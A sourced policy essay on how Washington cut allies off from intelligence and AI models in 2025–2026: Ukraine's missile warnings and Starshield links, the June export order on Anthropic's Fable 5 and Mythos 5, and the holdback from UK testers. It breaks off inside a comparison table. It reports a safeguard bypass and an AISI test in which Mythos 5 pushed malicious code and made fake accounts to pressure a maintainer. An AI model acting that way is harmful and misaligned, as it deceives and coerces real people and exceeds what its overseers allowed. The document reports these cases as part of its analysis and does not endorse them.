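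The administration has not confirmed the directive. Gabbard's office referred questions to the White House, which did not respond, according to Particle.news' *Gabbard Bars Five Eyes From Ukraine Peace-Talk Intelligence With NOFORN Directive*. Several outlets carried the story, including the Kyiv Independent in *Trump's intelligence chief ordered halt to intelligence sharing on Russia-Ukraine peace talks* (2025), but all relied on CBS and its unnamed intelligence sources. The precise date and wording make CBS's report credible, but they do not establish it as fact.

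If the report is accurate, this cutoff differed from the one in March. None of the accounts mentions a demand on the four allies, so the United States was probably trying to protect its negotiating position rather than punish them. The allies could still learn about the talks from the Ukrainians and through diplomatic channels, which the directive did not clearly restrict. But Britain would have lost American assessments of what Russia might accept, at a time when European governments were being asked to help guarantee any settlement.

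## The disputed interruption of intelligence to Ukraine in October 2026

In October 2026, American officials told Ukraine that they would stop sharing intelligence if it kept attacking Russian oil refineries. Within days, Russian ballistic missiles were reaching Kyiv without the usual warning from Ukraine's partners. Zelensky later said that the United States had restored intelligence sharing, but Washington maintained that the sharing had never stopped. By contrast, the director of the CIA had confirmed the March 2025 suspension on television. There is strong evidence for the October threat, but only circumstantial evidence that Washington carried it out.

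### The threat over Russian refineries

The dispute grew out of Trump's agreement with Vladimir Putin to bring Russian diesel to American and world markets, which US officials said would lower prices. Ukrainian drones were attacking Russian refineries at the time, and had set Moscow's on fire on 20 September. On 10 October Axios reported that two of Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, had warned a Ukrainian delegation in Miami. They said Trump would end Kyiv's access to American intelligence unless the attacks stopped, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump administration threatens to cut intelligence sharing and weapons sales to Ukraine* (2026). That weekend the State Department and the Pentagon gave similar warnings to officials in Ukraine and Europe, and American officers contacted Ukrainian commanders directly.

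On 11 October Trump announced an "energy ceasefire" between Russia and Ukraine. *US threatens to cut intel sharing with Ukraine* (Rushton, 2026) reports that the announcement surprised both sides. Within hours Russia struck a power plant in Kharkiv. American officials still called Mykhailo Drapatyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, and Pavlo Palisa, who handles military affairs in Zelensky's office, to say they would hold Kyiv responsible for any strike on Russian energy sites during the ceasefire. They threatened to stop sharing intelligence and to halt PURL, a scheme under which mainly NATO members pay for American weapons for Ukraine. PURL had supplied $6.7 billion worth of weapons in its first year.

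The Washington Post reported on 14 October that US intelligence officials had also warned the Ukrainian embassy that the US would immediately stop sharing intelligence if Ukraine struck more energy sites. The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. threatens to halt intelligence sharing if Ukraine continues striking Russian refineries* (2026) quotes the newspaper's source as saying "anyone with a Ukrainian-sounding last name got a call".

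An American representative denied that anyone had threatened Ukraine. The denial is hard to believe because Palisa told the Financial Times on the record that he had received threats, Zelensky confirmed them, and European officials described similar ones to CNN.

Ukraine's response is less clear. Zelensky signalled that he was willing to observe the ceasefire but wanted to know exactly what it involved. By 15 October, Ukraine was denying that it had attacked refineries since Trump's announcement. Lastovyria (2026) writes in *Why this U.S. intel cutoff was different* that Ukraine refused to halt the strikes. The two accounts are compatible if Kyiv refused in Miami and then held back for a time after 11 October. Any restraint had ended by 15 November, when the Ukrainian military announced that it had hit an oil refinery near Nizhnekamsk, deep inside Russia, as Kullab (2026) reported in *Zelenskyy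 says Starshield restrictions threaten Ukraine’s energy defenses ahead of winter*.

### Which warnings failed

Without American notice of a launch, Ukraine may not see a ballistic missile until it is already close to its target.

Published accounts disagree about which nights the warnings failed, partly because the attacks ran past midnight. The warnings first failed on the evening of 12 October, when missiles hit Kyiv before the Ukrainian air force could issue a red alert. The air force said it had received no information about the launch. The next day, Trump denied that the United States had stopped sharing intelligence.

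More missiles then killed three people in Kyiv and hit a power plant and a block of flats. The New Voice of Ukraine dates these strikes to "overnight on October 13" and an air force statement about missing warnings to the night of 14 October, but both fit the night of 13–14 October. The air force said its partners gave no warning of the first strike but warned of the next three waves.

Zelensky reported another failure on 19 October, when Russia attacked the power grid, according to PBS News. A day later he announced that the United States had restored intelligence sharing, including warnings of ballistic missiles. *US restores ballistic missile warnings to Ukraine* (Murdoch, 2026) describes this as the end of a week without advance notice. That overstates the gap, since Ukraine's air force had acknowledged three warnings on 14 October. Lastovyria lists failures on 13–14 and 19 October but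 leaves out the evening of the 12th. Together, the accounts describe three failures in eight days, with some warnings in between.

### Whether anyone ordered a halt

Ukrainian officials gave different accounts of the problem. After the first missed warnings, Zelensky said Washington had not acted on its threat to stop sharing. But on 14 October other officials said the United States appeared to have stopped sharing some forms of key intelligence, and they blamed the Pentagon, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv*. Zelensky's announcement on 20 October that sharing had been restored implied that there had been an interruption, but it could have been either deliberate or the result of a technical fault.

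Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, denied on 19 October that there had been any pause. American officials told Politico that bad weather and technical problems had affected missile detection. Lastovyria found that Ukrainian experts and senior officials had little trust in this explanation. One of them, the aviation specialist Bohdan Dolintse, argued that missile warning, missile detection and Starlink, a satellite internet service, had all failed at once. He put the chance of failure in a highly reliable military system at one in a million or less.

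Dolintse's figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Missile detection and missile warning are two stages of one process, so a single fault could disrupt both. Starlink's owner later admitted to restricting it, so its failure was not due to chance. The timing is better evidence for Ukraine's case, because the first missed warning came within days of an explicit threat to withhold this kind of intelligence. If weather was the cause, that timing would be a remarkable coincidence.

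There are also reasons to doubt that Washington ordered a halt. The threat was to end all intelligence sharing, and that did not happen. The Washington Post's source said on 14 October that the United States had not cut off intelligence, "at least not in full". If Washington did order a halt to missile warnings, their resumption partway through an attack is hard to explain. Someone may have wanted a brief demonstration, or one part of the American system may have stopped sending warnings while another continued. No American official has publicly described either scenario, and no written order has surfaced.

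The lack of a published order is weak evidence, however. The reported directive of July 2025 on the peace talks went unreported for a month, and according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *US reportedly halts intelligence sharing on Russia Ukraine peace talks* (2025), it restricted sharing even between American agencies. Far fewer people would be able to leak an order to hold back missile warnings for a few hours.

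### The slowdown of Starlink and Starshield

While the warnings were failing, Ukraine also began to lose satellite connections to its fastest drones. Its forces use Starlink, which is run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, and a military version called Starshield. From about 14 October, someone limited how fast a terminal could move and stay connected. The limit makes little difference to soldiers using a terminal in a trench, but the operator of a fast drone can lose contact with it in flight.

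Commanders reported lost drones and disrupted missions, according to *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted* (Blann and Morton, 2026). Ukrainian officials said the limit made it harder to intercept the Shahed attack drones that Russia sends against cities, but Lastovyria's newsletter reported that the interception rate fell only minimally during the slowdown. The limit may have harmed Ukraine's attacks behind the front more. AAP's *Musk says he was behind Starlink speed restriction* (2026) credits fast, medium-range drones using Starshield with helping Ukraine gain an advantage in several areas that year.

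The connections recovered on 24 October. That morning, RBC-Ukraine's *Starlink restores service in Ukraine up to 100 MPH, sources say* (2026) put the new speed limit at 161 km/h. A few hours later, *Ukraine’s Ministry of Defence records the restoration of Starlink/Starshield speed* (2026) reported stable connections above 400 km/h. The lower figure may describe an early stage of the recovery, which Zelensky said had begun overnight.

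Later that day Musk wrote that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms by using the civilian service for drone attacks, and that SpaceX had closed the "loophole" the week before. He said the US government controlled Starshield, adding, "What they decide to do is up to them." Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, replied that restrictions already made it impossible to use the civilian service for such attacks.

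Musk's post establishes that SpaceX deliberately restricted Starlink, but not who restricted Starshield, which mattered more to Ukraine's drones. On 21 October, PBS News cited reports that Musk had also ordered the Starshield slowdown. Rubio had assured Zelensky that Starshield was more under government control, which would suggest that Washington was responsible, but Trump said that he had not made the decision and that people should not blame Musk.

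The limit had returned by 12 November, according to *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (Zoria, 2026). This time, Zelensky said that SpaceX appeared to have imposed it. He said interceptor drones were losing contact above 161 km/h along the front line and over Russian-occupied territory. By 27 November, military sources said the limit applied only over occupied territory, where it was hampering medium-range strikes, according to *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026). A technical fault would be unlikely to follow the edge of occupied territory, so someone almost certainly chose to impose the November limit, but nobody has shown who.

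No one has shown that the slowdown was part of the pressure over refineries, either. Beskrestnov said Ukraine did not rely on Starlink for long-range attacks inside Russia, so slowing the service could punish Ukraine for hitting refineries but could not stop the strikes. In PBS News' *Zelenskyy details rift with Ukraine's dismissed defense minister Fedorov*, Zelensky says that earlier in 2026 Musk refused to let Ukraine use Starlink for strikes deep inside Russia because he considered it a dangerous escalation. Musk could have restricted Starlink in October for the same reason, without any request from Washington.

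### A cutoff that Washington can deny

The United States admitted suspending intelligence to Ukraine in March 2025 but made no such admission in October 2026. On the night of 13–14 October, Ukraine received warnings of three waves of missiles but not of the first strike. An American official might have withheld that warning, the satellites might have missed the launch, or the message might have been late. Investigators could only tell which by comparing what the satellites recorded with what American officers sent, and the United States holds both sets of records. Ukraine could check whether warnings failed more often after the threat than before it, but three failures are too few to rule out bad luck.

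Denying an interruption also makes it harder for the ally to protest. A government can quote an announced suspension and ask what would end it, but Ukraine was complaining about an interruption that Trump and Rubio said had not happened. If Ukraine had promised not to attack the refineries, it could not have checked whether Washington had done what it agreed to in return, because Washington did not admit to withholding anything. When the satellite connections recovered, Zelensky thanked Trump and the State Department for their help, though neither had accepted responsibility for the slowdown.

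The uncertainty also harmed the United States. Once its officials had threatened to stop sharing intelligence, Ukrainians had good reason to treat any missing warning as punishment. If weather did hide the launches, the United States lost much of Ukraine's trust over a cutoff it never ordered. The Reagan administration punished New Zealand publicly in 1985 partly to deter other countries, but a hidden cutoff is a poor way to do that. It works better as private pressure on a government that has already heard the threat.

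The most immediate difficulty for Ukraine was planning. A government that knows warnings have stopped can tell people to sleep in shelters and keep rescue crews away from bombed sites for longer. But if warnings arrive only on some nights, it can't tell whether silence means that no missile is coming or that nobody has passed on the alert. Ruslan Alexeyenko, who leads a fire and rescue unit in the Kyiv region, told Lastovyria that Russia often hits the same place again after rescuers arrive, so his crews move to a safe distance when they receive a warning. Without one, they keep working at the site.

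## The June 2026 US order that closed Anthropic's newest models to foreigners

On 12 June 2026, four months before Ukraine's missile warnings failed, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners everywhere from two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. The order cut off every ally, including Britain, for eighteen days. The allies lost access as a side effect of a dispute between the US government and Anthropic over whether one of the models was safe to offer to the public. The order was not aimed at changing any ally's policy.

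### Three days on the market

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. It therefore gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for using such models to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was open to the public, but smaller AI systems monitored each conversation and blocked requests that looked like hacking.

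The order reached Anthropic at 5.21pm Washington time on a Friday. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company it needed a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times, quotes this wording and says he threatened civil and criminal penalties. Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore applied to a British engineer working at Anthropic on a temporary visa, but not to a colleague with a green card.

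Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. The company reportedly had 90 minutes to respond (Key, 2026, *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*). But Willison, a programmer who was querying Fable 5 about once a minute, logged the first failure at 9.59 that evening (about three o'clock on Saturday morning in London), more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*). Anthropic either overran the deadline or had longer than reported.

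### How one letter could bar foreigners everywhere

The order rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of American goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which it tightened in 2020 to cut off Huawei's chip supply.

Lutnick cited two provisions, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. One, in the act, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

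New export controls often begin as published rules that companies can comment on. BIS can skip that step by privately sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence and takes effect immediately. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but those letters dealt with specific customers. Lutnick's letter covered every customer abroad and every foreign person in the United States.

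In theory, foreigners could still have used the models under the individual licences the letter required, but Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Commerce does not need their approval to issue an "is informed" letter. Commerce could therefore cut off Britain without the agreement of the State Department, which is responsible for relations with Britain.

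### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as, among other things, sending an item out of the United States or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The second kind is called a "deemed export". If an American company shows a controlled chip design to a French engineer in Texas, the law treats that as an export to France.

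To apply these rules to Anthropic's users, the government had to treat answering a foreigner's question as handing over the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this "a considerable stretch". A user with hosted access never receives the model's weights or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology. Under three BIS advisory opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014 and still on its website, remote use of cloud software is also not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

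The government could reply that access to a model can leak its technology. In "distillation", a rival developer asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak because the rules already exempt a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that runs on a computer is not a deemed export, even though engineers can, with effort, work out the source code from it.

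Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, suggested a different basis in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might itself be an export. This is closer to the government's concern, but it would justify blocking only dangerous answers, while the order also stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 for harmless tasks such as drafting a letter. Rozenshtein thought a complete ban would be defensible only if Anthropic's safeguards did not work.

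The provision on military intelligence is especially hard to apply to Britain, because it concerns a short list of mostly hostile countries. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to require licences worldwide. Commerce might have argued that the order had to cover allies because a Chinese user can pose as a British one, but Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. Commerce withdrew the order a week later but did not give up its claim to the power.

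### The dispute over Fable 5's safeguards

The government feared that people could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use hacking abilities Anthropic had reserved for Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round the safeguards, and officials learned of their report. Rozenshtein summarises the administration's side as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused. He described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

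Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that were already known. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that no developer can yet make a model impossible to trick, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop new releases across the industry. The company had relied on several layers of protection to make serious misuse expensive and easy to detect.

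The public evidence favours Anthropic on how serious this particular weakness was. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found them too, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. However, Anthropic was defending its own product, and its first statement did not mention that Fable 5 had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 June. It found that every other model it tested could do the same. The government has not published an analysis that would let others check its position. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Anthropic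 says CAISI later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

The order seems to have had two motives, hostility to Anthropic and worry about what its models could do, and neither had anything to do with Britain. Many observers suspected a grudge. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that in February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans at the time to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Two weeks later, though, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to approved customers at the government's request. This suggests that officials were genuinely worried about such models in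 general, even if hostility to Anthropic helps explain why they gave it an order when they only made a request of OpenAI.

### Britain asks for an exemption

Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend lobbying the White House to restore British access. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Another official told the New York Post, in a report reposted by Awesome Capital (2026), that exempting even a G7 ally would be "completely illogical".

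On the government's own reasoning, that was probably right. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites reports that officials wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether while they assessed the risks, and were not trying to target Britain or Europe. A British exemption would have put one of the models back on the market. It would also have been hard to apply, because Anthropic could not tell British users from anyone else. An exemption for named organisations, such as GCHQ or the AI Security Institute (AISI), would have been much easier to apply, and Lutnick granted such an exemption to organisations in the United States on 26 June.

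Lutnick's wording made no exception for any Five Eyes country, and there is no sign that Washington consulted one beforehand. A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the government was "in touch with" Washington and monitoring the situation, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister also said that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations to test both models before release. This gave Britain knowledge of the models' risks but no say over whether the public could use them. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that "nobody's done anything wrong", but that it would be wrong not to learn the lesson and diversify, according to Bloomberg Law's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

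Allied leaders then tried to negotiate together. At the G7 summit in Évian, France, they talked to Lutnick about letting "trusted partners", either allied states or companies, use the most advanced American models, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. French President Emmanuel Macron also discussed the idea with leaders and technology executives on 17 June.

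### What the allies went without

The Next Web reported that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost tools they had built around Fable 5, but Key judged the disruption minimal because the model had been available for only a few days. Key's view is more convincing, since few hospitals could have come to depend on a new model in three days, and those that tried it could go back to Opus 4.8. The order would have done far more harm if it had come six months later.

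Losing Mythos 5 mattered more for security, because its users were looking for flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted by the loss", but it did not name an affected country or an unrepaired flaw. Few users abroad had had the models long enough to measure what they lost.

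Anthropic had given an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to about 200 organisations, and some of them kept access. Two American companies, Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, confirmed that they still had it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join Glasswing but learned that it would no longer get access. Anthropic did not explain how it was deciding these cases. The threat of prosecution may have made it more cautious with foreign bodies than the letter required.

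For the first two weeks, British companies did not fall behind American ones, because Americans had also lost access to the new models. That changed on 26 June, when the US government began restoring access.

### The terms on which access returned

Lutnick's second letter, of 26 June, lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Mayer Brown reports that Lutnick called the organisations "certain trusted partners", the phrase the G7 leaders had used. But Anthropic described those regaining access as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. A British engineer at one of them could therefore use Mythos 5 again while the British government was still waiting for access. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

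On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Britain regained it at the same time as everyone else, as officials had predicted when they ruled out exemptions for particular countries. Mythos 5 was slower to reach the allies. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. An update on 1 July said that access to both models had been restored but did not mention the foreign partners.

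According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new safeguard that blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The safeguard also led to more refusals of harmless requests for all users, including those in allied countries.

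The department reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. It did not define a breach or promise anyone notice, a hearing or an appeal. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the administration's voluntary process for releasing new models. That warning was for American developers, but their foreign customers will also lose access if BIS carries it out in the same way.

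## The US request to keep new models from British testers in autumn 2026

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until US agencies had tested them. The request had no legal force, unlike the June export order, but Anthropic appears to have complied. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its position, and AISI has since tested at least one Anthropic model before release.

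### What AISI received and what it gave back

Rishi Sunak's government set up AISI in November 2023, and the institute is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Leading developers let it test their models before release. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, describes this arrangement as voluntary, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that changing it would take new legislation.

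AISI can see more than a paying customer can. Someone testing the public version of Fable 5 learns about its safeguards against hacking but little about what the model could do without them. AISI tested Mythos 5 with those safeguards off. It uses this access to run simulated attacks on company networks, and consults the National Cyber Security Centre when designing them. The officials who defend British networks can therefore learn what an attacker with the same model might achieve.

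In return, the companies get a second set of expert testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, and that evaluators in the United States and elsewhere use Inspect, AISI's free testing software.

Some of what AISI reports is unwelcome. In July 2026 it discovered that models had acted against real people during its cyber tests. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. It published an incident report in August and has since tightened its security.

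The US government's testing also depends on agreements with the companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the government's 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda of understanding. Britain and the United States signed a memorandum in April 2024 to develop tests for advanced models together, but AISI still depended on the companies for access to the models.

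### The request and the reasons for it

The US government had spent months building a process for reviewing AI models. Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House, briefed companies on a planned executive order that would let intelligence and other agencies review models. In June, Trump signed an order that promised a "voluntary process" for companies to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release and ruled out turning this into a licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. On 4 August officials met technology leaders to settle the details. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) said it was unclear whether the White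 House would ever publish those details.

Politico revealed on 24 September that the National Cyber Director's office had made the request about AISI. Its sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, so there is little doubt that the office made the request.

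The senior official gave Politico two reasons. The developers are American companies, and the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were safe before partners received the models. A model that is good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and Washington wanted American organisations to use that head start to fix their own software.

Trump's remarks suggest another motive, resentment of foreign regulators. According to Коммерсантъ's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the dispute, he said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had just promised at the United Nations to seek common international safety standards. Such resentment could explain why the White House singled out a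 British testing body, but the official who defended the request did not mention it.

No American official is known to have cited the July incident, in which a British test of an American model spilled onto the open internet. But the incident gave Washington another possible reason for caution, and Mythos 5.1 was the next version of the model involved.

### Which models AISI did not receive

AISI did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it to approved partners on 1 September. Jones (2026) writes in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic said at the time that only "a set of US organisations" could use the model and that it was working with the US government to add foreign partners. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute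 did not have access.

Коммерсантъ dates the request to late September. Anthropic had launched the model three weeks before Politico's story, so this cannot have been a response to a request made then, as some accounts present it. Either the White House made the request well before anyone reported it, or Anthropic had already agreed to similar limits. The company's launch announcement fits both explanations, since it shows the government was already involved in deciding which foreigners could have the model.

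The senior official called the US-first rule "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's earlier access casts doubt on that claim, at least if the rule bars British testing before release. The institute tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch in June. It also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release, the same week Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI testing it. American agencies may have finished testing Astra sooner, or the White House may have applied the rule to Anthropic first and extended it to OpenAI later.

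The evidence that later models were withheld is weaker. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's second refusal within a month. But Kelly inferred this from Politico's report of the request, and neither company confirmed it. There is also no firm evidence that OpenAI withheld anything. Once a model is on sale, AISI can test the public version, but it needs the company's help to test the model without its safeguards.

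### Why a request was enough

According to Kommersant, Politico found that neither company objected to the request, and both declined to comment.

Anthropic had good reasons not to refuse. The Commerce Department could restore its export controls if Anthropic broke its promise to cooperate on new releases, and Anthropic needed official cooperation to offer Mythos 5.1 to more customers. The request came from a different office, but a company in that position would be unlikely to refuse without knowing how the Commerce Department would react.

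OpenAI had not faced an export order, but in June it had already restricted the release of its next models at the administration's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees this was "not our preferred long term model" but that the company would work with the government. By July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

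Britain had much less leverage than Washington. A company that refused a US request risked losing its foreign customers overnight, as Anthropic had in June, whereas disappointing AISI meant losing a useful set of tests and some goodwill in London. The British government also avoided a public quarrel with Anthropic. When the Mythos 5.1 story broke, the Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". But *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that Washington alone would review frontier models in future.

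### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cites the Telegraph as reporting that the change covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Reuters did not confirm the report in its story, carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), because representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond.

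The lobbying probably took place, since a testing body this important to British policy was worth a minister's time. It is less clear whether it changed the US position. That explanation comes from one newspaper and flatters the British government, and neither side has said what Narayan offered or whom he persuaded.

Britain did not soften its line on regulation, if that was what the Americans wanted in return. Narayan was due to give a speech in London the day after the Telegraph's story, warning that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. He also planned to announce tougher rules on reporting AI-related security breaches at companies that run critical infrastructure.

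American policy was also changing for reasons unconnected with Britain. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, and Reuters saw the decision on AISI as part of a softer attitude to international safety work. US agencies may simply have finished reviewing the models, in which case the original request would have lapsed, although the Telegraph described a change of policy.

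The interruption in access lasted longer than the 17 days Cavanaugh and Camilleri give, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. Forty days passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the first report of a reversal, and AISI would normally have received the model before its launch. Neither Butcher nor The Straits Times reported that AISI had received Mythos 5.1 itself.

### Whether early access resumed

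AISI's publications in December are better evidence than the October reports because they describe tests that AISI ran. AISI based the findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), dated 2 December, on "pre-deployment testing". The models included a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Anthropic had therefore restored both parts of the earlier arrangement, early access and access without safeguards, for the next version of the model it had withheld.

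The evidence for OpenAI is less direct. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reported tests of both models without their cyber safeguards. AISI could hardly have run these tests without OpenAI's cooperation. But GPT-6.2 Astra had come out in November, so the tests could have taken place after its launch. The tests show that the two organisations were working together, though they may never have stopped.

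凤凰网科技 also mentions a newer model that AISI identified only by the code name DERWENT, without naming its owner. The code name suggests that a developer had shared the model before announcing it, though AISI could have had other reasons for hiding the name. None of these results shows whether Google DeepMind has resumed sharing unreleased models.

They also don't show how long AISI had each model. Suppose a company gives US agencies a model 30 days before release and they need 25 days to review it. If AISI has to wait until they finish, it gets five days, which may be too few for its longer tests. Washington could have dropped its objection to British testing before release and still insisted that US agencies go first.

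### An American head start

The request was reasonable if its purpose was only to decide who tested first. The models came from American companies, the United States had its own testers, and the powerful hacking abilities of recent models gave it good reason to check them early. Britain would probably want the same priority for a British model. The interruption was also short, and AISI regained the kind of access it had before.

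But this explanation does not fit Mythos 5.1 well. Anthropic had already released the model to American organisations while AISI was still waiting, so the delay affected more than the order of official tests. It fits better with Washington's stated aim of securing American systems first, since it gave American defenders a head start over British ones. British networks would benefit from some of the resulting repairs, because they use much of the same software, but in the meantime British officials would not know which attacks the model made possible.

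Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted. The events support this conclusion even if Washington acted for sensible reasons, because one White House office could interrupt the access without a law, a published order or any duty to consult London. The reversal, also informal, restored AISI's access without giving the institute any known right to keep it, so the White House could make the same request about the next model.

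## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In five of the seven cases, Washington wanted an ally to change a policy. In the two AI cases, it had other aims, but allies still lost access.

| Case | Trigger | US demand | Who gave the order | What stopped | What continued | How long | Did the ally change course? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1973 | Dispute over the "Year of Europe" | Private talks with Washington and a declaration linking defence and trade | Kissinger, with Nixon's agreement | Some intelligence, chiefly imagery | Probably most signals exchange | Weeks | On procedure only |
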